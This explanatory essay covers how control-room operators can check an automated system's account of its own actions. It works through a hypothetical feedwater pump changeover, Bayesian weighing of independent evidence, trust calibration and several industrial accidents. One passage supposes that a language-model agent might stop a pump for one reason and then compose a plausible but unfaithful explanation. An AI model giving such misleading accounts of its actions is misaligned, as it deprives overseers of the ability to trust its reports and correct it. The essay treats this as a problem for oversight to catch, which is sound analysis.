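# How a control-room operator can verify an automated system's account of its own actions

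## Control rooms, automated supervisors and the accounts they give

In supervisory control, software operates a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. Power stations, chemical plants, electricity grids, water networks and the flight decks of modern airliners work this way. Plant operators sit in a control room, usually out of sight of the machinery, and know its condition mainly from their screens. When something happens that nobody in the room ordered, the first explanation often comes from the software that may have caused it, and someone has to decide whether to believe that explanation.

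The supervisory system is the software, whether conventional or AI. The shift supervisor commands the room and decides whether the system may go on operating after an event. The system's account is any information it gives the operator about what it did, what it sensed, what resulted and why. It may be a lamp, a stock message or a paragraph of prose.

### What the software does and what the operator sees

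The software does most of its work without anyone's approval. A controller compares a measured value, such as the water level in a boiler, with a target called the setpoint, and moves a valve until the two agree. A supervisory computer sits above many such controllers and changes their setpoints. Honeywell's *Future of Supervisory Systems in Process Industries* (1997), a vendor's history, describes an early use in starting up a continuous polymer process. The right setpoints keep shifting during start-up, and operators who adjusted them by hand often overcompensated and disturbed the process further. The first computers helped by changing the setpoints automatically.

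Some systems only advise. *ATC Automation Concepts*, a NASA research presentation by Erzberger, describes air traffic tools that computed landing schedules and descent advice, which controllers could use or ignore. Such a system has few actions of its own to account for. Software that acts first and reports afterwards is the harder case.

An operator monitors and controls a pump through a chain of equipment. A sensor turns pressure into an electrical signal, a computer turns the signal into a number, and a screen displays it. If the number crosses a limit that an engineer chose, an alarm sounds. Commands travel the other way, from the software to a circuit breaker or motor starter and then to the motor. To check what the pump is doing without relying on any of this equipment, the operator has to send somebody to look at it.

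### A pump changeover at 03:12

In a steam power plant, feedwater pumps push water into the boiler. Suppose that during a night shift, pump B is running and pump C is on standby. At 03:12 pump B stops and pump C starts, without anyone in the control room touching anything. A message appears on the operator's screen: "I stopped pump B because suction pressure fell below its limit, and started pump C."

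Suction pressure is the pressure of the water at the pump's inlet. If it drops too far, vapour bubbles form in the water and can damage the pump, so the message describes a sensible action. The boiler still has water, but the shift supervisor must decide what to do, and that depends on whether the message is true. If it is, something upstream is starving the pumps of water, and pump C may be affected next. If it is false, a healthy pump may be standing idle while the software that stopped it controls the other one. The event is invented, but its details are ordinary.

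### Automation surprise

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, the human-factors researchers Woods and Sarter (1998) use "automation surprise" for situations in which an aircraft's automatic flight system takes an action that the crew did not expect, or fails to take one that they did. Their evidence, drawn from conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, indicates that the surprise begins with a gap between what the crew think they have set the automation to do and what it will in fact do. Crews generally noticed this gap when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays, and sometimes had little time left to recover.

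Woods and Sarter found that an automated system is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, identifies two main causes, poor mental models and poor information about the automation's state, and argues that they need different remedies. The pump changeover had no immediately preceding instruction, and the message on the screen is meant to remedy the weak feedback.

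An operator can miss an automated system's accurate account of what it is doing. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, reprinted a pilot's report of an approach to Atlanta in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993). The autopilot was following the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. The captain turned a knob to preset a heading and, without either pilot realising, pushed it in far enough to make the autopilot hold its present heading instead. A small window on the panel correctly changed from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD", but the reporting pilot missed it. The steering bar on the main display stayed centred because it now referred to the heading rather than the beam. The aircraft drifted towards the parallel approach path. The pilot caught the error when a separate display of raw beam data disagreed with the steering display, and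 by then the controller was about to call. This is one voluntary report, so it cannot establish how often pilots miss such changes.

Wiener is also the source of the questions that people in this field quote most. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he spent three years studying crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. In short form, the questions are "what is it doing?", "why is it doing that?" and "what will it do next?" *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, quotes these three and a fourth, "how did I get here?", while Woods and Sarter print a longer list that includes the three and extends Wiener's.

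Barshi and colleagues report that pilots still ask such questions, and their analysis of the 737 MAX shows how a design can make them unanswerable. Pulling back on the control column stopped the trim motor if the autopilot was wrongly trimming the nose down, but not if a newer program called MCAS was doing the trimming, because the designers had disabled the cut-off switch whenever MCAS was active. Anyone with the logic in front of them could fully predict this behaviour, but a pilot who could not tell which program was moving the trim could not predict whether pulling back would help. The crew of the first of the two aircraft that crashed did not know that MCAS existed.

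The operator can learn from the 03:12 message what the system did and why, which were Wiener's first two questions, but not what it will do next, which was the third. The screen doesn't show whether the system will stop pump C and leave the boiler without feedwater if the pressure there falls as well.

All this evidence comes from cockpits. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener judged that the findings "probably apply equally" to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing.

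### What automation leaves to people

Expecting the operator to have watched the suction pressure all along is asking too much, for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her argument starts with the designer, who automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, plus the job of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

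Automation takes away the practice operators need to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched for a year may have become inexperienced again, and an inexperienced operator cannot easily tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Someone who has only been watching also lacks a feel for the plant's present condition. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Operators also tend to be called on when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

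Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

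The last step of Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to the pump message. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and using more information. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, because if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the person should apply.

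Her argument rests on other people's studies, and not every related claim has held up. Wiener and his collaborator Renwick Curry suspected that cockpit automation removes small errors but makes more severe ones more likely. In a simulator experiment that Wiener reports, there was no statistically significant difference in the severity of errors between crews in a traditional DC-9 and crews in its more automated successor, the MD-88. That result does not bear on the loss of practice, but it is a reason not to treat every pessimistic claim about automation as settled.

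The impossibility Bainbridge describes concerns checking in real time, which leaves open the option of checking an account after the event. She ends by observing that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and checking afterwards is closer to that kind of work. If the system stopped one pump and started another, the operator can still ask why ten minutes later. How much time operators have depends on the plant. Woods and Sarter point out that demands for information and communication rise with the trouble in the underlying process, so a check that requires a long exchange with the computer will tend to be needed when nobody can spare the attention.

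The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes a similar distinction between display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what an AI system is doing, and explainability, which provides the logic behind an action afterwards. The committee thought that in fast situations people will decide mainly on the display, and explanations will mostly help them understand the system better next time. The shift supervisor at 03:12 is somewhere in between, because the changeover is over but the decision about the system is still to come.

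### Fixed accounts and composed ones

Suppose the panel has a lamp marked PUMP B STOPPED. Depending on what an engineer chose years earlier, it might light when the software issues a stop command, when the circuit breaker opens, or when a sensor finds that the shaft is no longer turning. One of these can happen without the others. But an operator can learn which condition lights the lamp, because the drawings show it and it stays the same every night. The lamp can still mislead, though mostly in ways that somebody could have listed in advance.

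An engineer can attach a sentence to one branch of the control program in the same way. When the low-pressure branch runs, it sends the stop command and prints the stock text. The same few lines of code produce both the stop and the message, so the reason given in the message is as reliable as the programming. Some early AI systems worked on this principle. MYCIN, a rule-based expert system described by the National Academies, explained a conclusion by printing the chain of rules that led to it. These traces improved trust and insight, but they reflected a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. Later deep-learning systems are hard for both people and other software to inspect.

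A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text piece by piece. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model takes in instructions and data, then writes a request in a set format, such as a request to stop pump B. This request is called a tool call. Ordinary software outside the model carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then continues.

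An agent of this kind composes the 03:12 message on the spot. It may have the pressure readings and its own earlier tool calls to work from, and every word may be right. But no engineer wrote the sentence in advance, no drawing shows which condition produces the word "stopped", and the same event tomorrow might produce different wording. Nothing in how such a model is built guarantees that the reason it gives is the one that led to the tool call. A composed message can look identical to a stock one on the operator's screen, although the two deserve quite different trust.

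A plant could also let a conventional controller run the pumps and use a language model only to describe the results. The "I" in the message would then be wrong, because the language model that wrote it did not stop any pumps.

The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office work that AI agents do while a person monitors them. Her points about lost practice and the dullness of monitoring seem to transfer easily enough. But her point about checking assumed a computer that followed written rules. There may be no written rule against which an operator could check a language-model agent's decision to stop pump B, however much time they had.

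### Four claims in one sentence

The message at 03:12 looks like one statement. It makes four kinds of claim, and each can be false while the others are true.

| Kind of claim | What the message asserts | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The system sent the stop command to pump B | A protective relay tripped the pump, and the system only registered the result |
| State | Pump B is stopped and pump C is running | The start command went out, but pump C's motor never turned |
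| Observation | Suction pressure was below its limit | The sensor had drifted, and the real pressure was normal |
| Reason | The low pressure is why the system acted | The system was making a routine pump change, and the pressure happened to dip at the same time |

The wording of the system's account blurs the differences between commands, readings and the state of the plant. "Started pump C" can mean both that the system sent a second command and that the pump is now running. "Suction pressure fell" describes the water, but the system had only a sensor reading. If the sensor was faulty, the system may have worked as designed and still given a false account of the plant.

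Each kind of claim needs its own evidence, and each failure calls for a different response. If the sensor has drifted, the supervisor needs an instrument technician and should check what else depends on that reading. If pump C never turned, the boiler is losing water, and the supervisor can work out blame later. The false reason is the hardest of the four to notice, because the claims about the pumps, the commands and the pressure would all be correct. But a supervisor who accepted it would expect the system to leave the pumps alone while the pressure held, and might be surprised again at the next routine change.

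## What a sound check of the system's account requires

To check any of the four claims in the 03:12 message, the supervisor needs evidence that would look different if that claim were false. For example, a record of the breaker opening is evidence about whether the system stopped pump B, but not about whether the suction pressure was really low.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

An action log can settle whether the system stopped pump B, provided that surrounding equipment recorded the log rather than the system itself. The order of the entries matters because a protective relay, which automatically disconnects a motor when it detects an electrical fault, may have acted first. The message is probably right on this point if the system sent the command before the breaker opened, but wrong if the breaker opened before any command.

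A record of the start command is poor evidence that pump C is running, and a closed breaker shows only that the motor has power. Water flowing out of the pump is much better evidence.

The system's recorded inputs can show that it received a low pressure reading, but an operator needs another measurement of the water, taken at 03:12, to confirm that the reading was right. A gauge read at 03:20 shows the pressure after one pump has stopped and another has started.

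The system's stated reason for an action is the hardest claim to settle because it depends on what the system would have done under other conditions. If the system stopped the pump because pressure was low, then, roughly, it would have left the pump running at normal pressure, but instruments record only what did happen. With a conventional controller, an engineer can find the branch of the program that ran, then rerun the program with only the pressure changed. An engineer can also rerun a language-model agent, but it may respond differently to identical inputs, so the reruns show what it tends to do and leave some doubt about why it stopped the pump at 03:12.

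Even a perfect rerun with one input changed can mislead. Suppose a routine changeover was also due at 03:12. The system would then have stopped pump B at normal pressure too, even though low pressure might still have caused the actual stop. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it is the one that produced the behaviour, so a faithful reason can fail this test.

### Independence from the suspected fault

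Independent evidence is evidence that the suspected fault could not also have corrupted, because it reached the operator by another path. Whether evidence is independent therefore depends on which fault the operator suspects. Suppose a second screen shows the reading from the same pressure sensor that the system uses, but receives it over wires that bypass the supervisory software. The second screen is independent evidence if the operator suspects the software of garbling the reading, but if the operator suspects the sensor, agreement between the screen and the system is very weak evidence that the reading is correct.

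A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or causes errors in several channels meant to check one another. The technical note *On the definition of common-cause failures* reports that engineers have no standard definition of the term. As early as 1969, American regulators asked reactor manufacturers to look for such failures. After reviewing event reports from 1980 to 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that they can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, which have spare equipment to cover ordinary breakdowns.

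*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for its reviewers, covers common-cause failures that result from hidden design defects in digital equipment. A defect can survive testing and stay unnoticed until an unusual plant condition triggers it in every copy at once. The guidance treats redundant equipment as potentially vulnerable if the copies share a design, run identical software, or depend on one another in ways that nobody identified. Shared networks, power supplies and display stations make such dependencies more likely and harder to trace.

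Before counting a backup as protection against a common-cause failure, the NRC wants a documented basis for thinking it "unlikely to be subject to the same" failure. The backup may work quite differently from the equipment it backs up. "Unlikely" is a weaker standard than "could not also have corrupted", but probably a more realistic one, because no engineer can list every way two instruments might fail together.

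One person's mistake can also affect both sources of evidence. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* (2016) lists maintenance errors and mistakes in scaling instruments among the causes that do not depend on the technology. If a technician used the same wrong figure to calibrate the system's sensor and a separate gauge with no wired connection to it, the two will agree and both be wrong.

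Using a second AI model to check the system's account has the same problem. Two copies of one language model are identical software, and they would usually read the same sensor data. A different model might detect that a message contradicts the data, but it could not detect from the same data that the sensor was bad. The NRC wrote its guidance for digital control equipment in nuclear plants, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation, but the argument about shared inputs applies to any software that reads them.

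### How far each piece of evidence should move the supervisor

Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Its odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are those odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence would appear if the first hypothesis were true, divided by how often it would appear if the second were true.

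Suppose either the suction pressure really fell, or the system's pressure sensor failed low and the system stopped a healthy pump. The numbers here are illustrative. The supervisor starts with a 20% chance of sensor failure, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The system reports low pressure in 99% of real pressure drops, because a message occasionally goes missing, and in 90% of sensor failures, because the software sometimes flags a bad reading. The likelihood ratio for sensor failure is therefore 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives about 0.227, so the report lowers the chance of sensor failure from 20% to about 18.5%.

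The confident, specific sentence should hardly change the supervisor's mind about the sensor, since it would very probably have appeared either way. A 99% reporting rate is weak evidence when the rate is still 90% in the cases the supervisor is worried about.

The operator can also check a gauge that has its own sensor and its own record of the pressure at 03:12. The table also gives figures for a gauge that shares the system's sensor. That gauge still reads normal in a fifth of failures, those in which the fault is in the wiring after the two signals split. The calculation for each gauge reading starts from the 18.5% obtained after accounting for the message.

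| Evidence | How often, if pressure is genuinely low | How often, if the sensor has failed | Chance of sensor failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports low pressure | 99% | 90% | 18.5% |
| Separate gauge reads low | 98% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Separate gauge reads normal | 2% | 97% | 92% |
| Gauge on the shared sensor reads low | 98% | 80% | 15.6% |
| Gauge on the shared sensor reads normal | 2% | 20% | 69% |

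A reading from the separate gauge comes close to confirming or refuting the system's account. The gauge on the shared sensor is useful mainly when its reading contradicts that account. A normal reading from it should alarm the supervisor, but a low reading adds almost no evidence.

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes conditional independence, which means that under any given hypothesis, the system's report doesn't change the chance of a particular gauge reading. Without that assumption, the supervisor needs to know how often the gauge reads low in sensor failures where the system has already reported low pressure. The 80% in the table is meant to be a figure of that kind.

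Forgetting the independence assumption produces false confidence. If the supervisor asks the system ten times whether the pressure was low and gets ten identical answers, treating them as independent would lower the estimated chance of sensor failure from 20% to about 9%. But if all ten answers come from the same stored reading, the last nine add no information, and the estimate should stay at 18.5%, its value after the first answer.

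Small common causes matter too. Suppose one sensor failure in twenty has a cause that also makes the separate gauge read low, such as a blocked pipe that feeds both instruments. After a low gauge reading, the chance of sensor failure would then be 1.8% instead of 0.7%. Even if the gauge never erred in any other way, the chance would still be about 1.1%. Past a certain point, a plant therefore gains more by separating its instruments than by buying more accurate ones.

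The starting figure of 20% is a guess, but the conclusion depends only partly on it. A supervisor who started at 5% would end at about 0.1% after a low reading on the separate gauge and 70% after a normal one. One who started at 50% would end at about 3% or 98%. They would disagree about how worried to be, but both would take a normal reading as a reason to distrust the sensor.

Comparing two hypotheses does not test a third. A low gauge reading would not show whether a protective relay had tripped pump B. Nor would it show why the system acted. Once the supervisor accepts that the pressure was low, the reading is equally likely whether the system acted because of the pressure or made a routine change at the same moment, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The plant's changeover schedule would be much better evidence. If no change was due that night, the routine explanation would be far less plausible.

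### Calibrated trust

Few supervisors would express their doubts about the system as a percentage. Instead, their degree of trust in it serves as the prior. In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A supervisor may distrust the software and still leave it running because everyone is busy.

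Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, or trust beyond those capabilities, leads people to misuse the automation, while distrust leads them to stop using automation that would have helped. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a 70% reliable system almost as much as a 99% reliable one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system in general.

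Specificity matters most for the pump message. The supervisor may have good reason to trust the software to control the water level but much less reason to trust its pressure reading tonight, for example because a technician replaced the sensor yesterday. Years of uneventful service would justify a low general suspicion, but they are not a good basis for the 20%. A better basis would be a list of past occasions when this system stopped a pump for low pressure, noting how many turned out to be sensor faults.

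People seem able, to some extent, to distrust one controller without distrusting others. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, which people could learn to work around. These findings come from conventional automation, however. If one language-model agent runs both the pumps and the valves, the two functions are not independent, and a bad report about a pump may be a good reason to doubt its reports about the valves.

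Lee and See advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend showing operators how the automation has performed in the past and in which situations, and revealing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better, because operators can tell when to rely on it. They don't say how often this would justify the loss of capability.

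### Explanations that are cheap to verify

The advice to reveal the automation's workings is in some tension with Fok and Weld's later paper, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They consider cases where an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. They argue that an explanation helps the pair do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance, to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

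The paper's clearest example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the route takes far less effort than solving the maze, so the person can accept the good answers and work only on the bad ones.

The AI need not be very accurate for this to work, as long as its errors are easy to catch. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly, but whose explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time without the AI would accept its correct answers and classify the rest themselves, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

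A check can also be able to confirm a claim but not disprove it. If a drawn route crosses a wall, the maze may still have an exit. Fok and Weld expect that a route to the recommended exit would hardly help someone check which of three exits is nearest, whereas the shortest routes to all three would. The pump message has the same weakness. The operator can look up whether "suction pressure fell below its limit", but if the system claimed that stopping pump B was the best response, the operator would need to see what else it could have done, such as reducing the boiler's load.

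Fok and Weld sort 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations enabled people to verify the AI's answer. In 24 of the tasks, they did not. Twenty-one of these showed no complementary performance, and in the other three people also achieved it with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. All five tasks with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. The difference is large, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. Most of the failures also involved one type of explanation, which marked the features of a case that had most influenced the AI, so the comparison may partly reflect what researchers chose to test.

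Fok and Weld hold that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. An explanation could misdescribe how the AI reached its answer and still be useful if it gave the person an easy way to confirm the answer. A perfectly faithful list of a large model's numerical weights would be useless for that purpose.

In their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in the same direction. They want qualified experts to test AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations that a second model constructs afterwards. They argue that such explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a completely faithful one would mean that the original model was no longer a black box. This argument seems too quick, since a short explanation can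 leave out nearly everything about a program and still correctly name the branch that ran.

The main objection to Fok and Weld is that explanations have other uses. They agree that explanations can help engineers debug a model, auditors examine it, and users learn what it can do, and they restrict their claim to individual decisions. Afroogh and colleagues also agree that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

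How much this reply matters depends on which decision the supervisor is making. A separate gauge can largely settle whether stopping pump B was right, whatever the system's real reason was. But to decide whether the system should keep control of pump C, the supervisor has to predict what it will do next, and the real reason matters a great deal for that. If the software stopped pump B on a fixed pressure rule, the supervisor can expect it to apply the same rule to pump C. If it stopped the pump for some other reason and then composed a plausible sentence about pressure, a correct gauge reading gives no such assurance. So Fok and Weld's argument seems right about the pump B stop but incomplete for deciding whether the system should keep control of pump C.

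Fok and Weld also distinguish two standards for judging that decision. Reliance is appropriate by the "outcome-graded" standard if the AI turns out to have been correct, and by the "strategy-graded" standard if the person had good reason at the time to expect the AI to do better than they would. They prefer the strategy-graded standard because nobody can follow a rule that depends on results they have not seen. By that standard, a supervisor acts well in accepting the pressure reading after the separate gauge confirms it, even though the sensor will have failed in about one of every 140 such cases.

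### Acting before the cause is known

Checking takes time, and meanwhile the system is still running the plant. Waiting for the result is a decision to leave it in charge.

Suppose it takes someone ten minutes to reach the separate gauge and read its record. In that time, again using illustrative numbers, pump C has a 5% chance of starving if the pressure is really low, and the software has a 10% chance of stopping the pump on the same false reading if the sensor has failed. Either way, the boiler loses its feedwater. The supervisor could gradually reduce the boiler's firing, which lowers electricity output and, we assume, removes the danger entirely. This is worth doing whenever the chance of losing feedwater, multiplied by the cost of losing it, exceeds the cost of the lost electricity.

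If the pressure is actually low, the supervisor should reduce firing when losing feedwater would cost more than 20 times as much as the reduction. If the sensor has failed, the threshold is 10 times. Above 20 times, the supervisor should therefore reduce firing at once, whatever the gauge shows. The choice depends on the cause only between 10 and 20 times. If the chance of sensor failure is 18.5%, the threshold is about 17 times.

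Blocking the software from stopping pump C would protect the boiler if the sensor has failed, but it could wreck the only pump still running if the pressure really is low. The supervisor therefore has good reason to check the gauge first. Early action is safe when it helps under every explanation that is still possible, and a supervisor can often find such an action well before finding the cause.

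The American nuclear industry changed its emergency procedures along these lines after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, recalls that the earlier procedures required workers to diagnose the cause of an accident before they knew which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the prescribed equipment was out of service. The NRC's *Task HF4*, part of this effort, was meant to let operators control an upset "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event".

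Operators still have to do some diagnosis. A technical document from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes crews who verify that the automatic safety systems have operated, follow a set logic to choose a procedure, and then bring the plant to a long-term safe state, up to the point where experts may step in. The crews need to know enough about the plant's condition to choose the right procedure, which is usually much less than a full explanation of the event.

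An article in the trade publication NS Energy recommends that any action in an unknown situation be "progressively safer", but it also tells workers never to proceed in the face of uncertainty. These industry maxims conflict here if the second is taken literally, because the supervisor would have to wait for the gauge while the software kept control of the last running pump. The second makes more sense as advice against continuing normal operation, in which case reducing the boiler's firing satisfies both.

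All of this assumes that the operator can reach a safe state without unacceptable consequences. A boiler usually has such a state, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its crew can at most rely less on the automation. A grid operator who disconnects a city to protect the network causes a blackout.

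## Accidents in which the control room's account was wrong or incomplete

The supervisor at 03:12 can send someone to read a separate gauge. Operators in several accidents also had independent evidence available. Some used it within minutes, some took hours or days, and some never connected the evidence in time. In five such cases, official investigators have reconstructed what the control room displayed, what was happening, and where else the operators could have looked.

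### A light wired to the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water.

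The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that a light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent a valve the signal to close. The Commission noted that the control room had this light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, yet the light could not reveal a stuck valve. After any fault between the signal and the valve's moving parts, the light looked just as it would with the valve shut, so it was no evidence of whether the valve had closed.

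The light accurately showed the command sent to the valve, but operators mistook it for an indication of the valve's position. An operator could easily misread the words "started pump C" in the same way, taking a report of a command as confirmation that the pump is running.

The escaping water left other traces. The valve discharged through a pipe into a drain tank, which spills into a sump at the bottom of the reactor building when it overfills. A later summary by the online outlet BTW Media lists drain piping that was hotter than normal, a filling sump, rising radiation in the building and falling coolant pressure. While the leak continued, operators cut back the emergency water supply and kept draining water from the system. They stopped the leak about two hours and 22 minutes after it began, by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

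None of those readings depended on the signal that controlled the light, but they were harder to interpret than a light. A hot drain pipe is weak evidence that the valve is stuck open if the valve has just opened and shut properly, or if it always seeps, and becomes strong evidence only when the pipe fails to cool. The operators had also never had specific training in the dangers of saturation, when water is at its boiling point and a further drop in pressure turns some of it to steam. The President's Commission concluded that the operators' errors had turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident, but it also blamed the equipment and the training for their failure to recognise the plant's condition.

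Closing the block valve early would have tested the light with little downside. It would have stopped the leak if the light was wrong. Otherwise, it would have blocked a line that was already shut, leaving the operators with one fewer way to relieve pressure until they reopened the valve.

### A successful shutdown that hid a failed one

On 22 February 1983, operators at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey knew that the Unit 1 reactor had shut down, but they missed a serious fault. They were starting up the reactor and had reached 20% power when they shut it down by hand. The automatic protection system had also sent a shutdown signal, but neither of the two reactor trip breakers opened until the operators gave the manual command. These breakers cut the power that holds the control rods out of the core, so that the rods drop in and stop the reaction.

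According to the NRC, the investigation that followed concentrated on why the operators had needed to shut the reactor down, and did not find the breaker failure. The plant restarted, and on 25 February, at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell to the level that requires an automatic shutdown. The protection system sent a valid signal, but both breakers stayed closed, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later. The NRC wrote in its evaluation of the plant's restart that people realised only then that much the same thing had happened three days before.

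According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, the NRC found that control-room indications and computer data from 22 February had shown the failure, but workers did not realise it. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, then its largest fine.

The automatic signal's failure was easy to miss because after any shutdown the breakers are open and the rods are in, whichever command caused it. A sequence-of-events record shows the order and timing of events by listing changes in switches, breakers, valves and alarms with fine time stamps. In a normal automatic shutdown, the breakers open a moment after the automatic signal. On 22 February they did not open until the manual signal. To notice this, someone had to ask which command had opened the breakers, and people had little reason to ask after a successful shutdown.

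The two breakers were supposed to back each other up, but the same latch mechanism had jammed in both. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the jamming to excessive wear from improper maintenance, which makes it a common-cause failure. The manual command evidently reached the breakers by a route that bypassed the jammed part. In July 1983 the NRC ordered changes at every American reactor (*Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*).

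### No alarms from a dead alarm system

Operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had even less information on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. The alarm and event-logging software for its part of the grid failed at about 14:14, according to BTW Media's summary of the official chronology. The first of the utility's 345-kilovolt transmission lines to fail by touching a tree did so at 15:05:41, more than 50 minutes later. The software had not alerted the operators that it had failed, and they saw no new alarms, just as they would have on a quiet day.

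Alarms report only trouble, so operators have to infer from their absence that all is well. That inference is sound while the alarm system works, but once the system stops working, the screen shows no alarms whether or not lines are failing.

FirstEnergy received independent evidence by telephone from people elsewhere on the grid, whose instruments did not depend on the utility's alarm software. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* names one phase of the afternoon for three line failures "and many phone calls". Even so, the utility "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", according to the task force, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

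A simple calculation suggests that the operators' doubts about the callers were more reasonable than they seem in hindsight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance the alarm system has failed unnoticed, that a working system never misses a lost line, and that a caller who reports a lost line is right nine times in ten.

| Calls reporting different lost lines, with no alarm on the screen | Chance that the alarm system is dead |
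|---|---|
| One | 9% |
| Two | 50% |
| Three | 91% |

An operator who trusts the alarms can reasonably conclude after one call that the caller is mistaken, but after three calls the odds are about ten to one that the alarm system is wrong. This calculation assumes that callers make mistakes independently. It also helps only if somebody adds up the calls, because three operators who took one call each could all reasonably have blamed the caller.

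The operators had some time to put the evidence together. The grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, and the regional cascade became uncontrollable only after about another hour of line losses and falling voltage. The investigators thought FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) mainly emphasized making the industry's reliability rules mandatory, so it did not treat the failed alarms as the whole explanation.

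### Missile warnings without missiles

One way to stop operators from mistaking a dead channel for a quiet one is to send messages over it continuously. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks on North America, did this in 1980. Its headquarters in Colorado sent messages to three other command posts so that each could see that its link was working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles.

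On 3 June 1980 a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's missile-warning messages with twos. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe what happened in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any indication of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as a precaution.

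Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, that SAC's count then jumped to 200 and that, six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly all landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts, then upgraded it to include more senior people. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

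Within minutes, however, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

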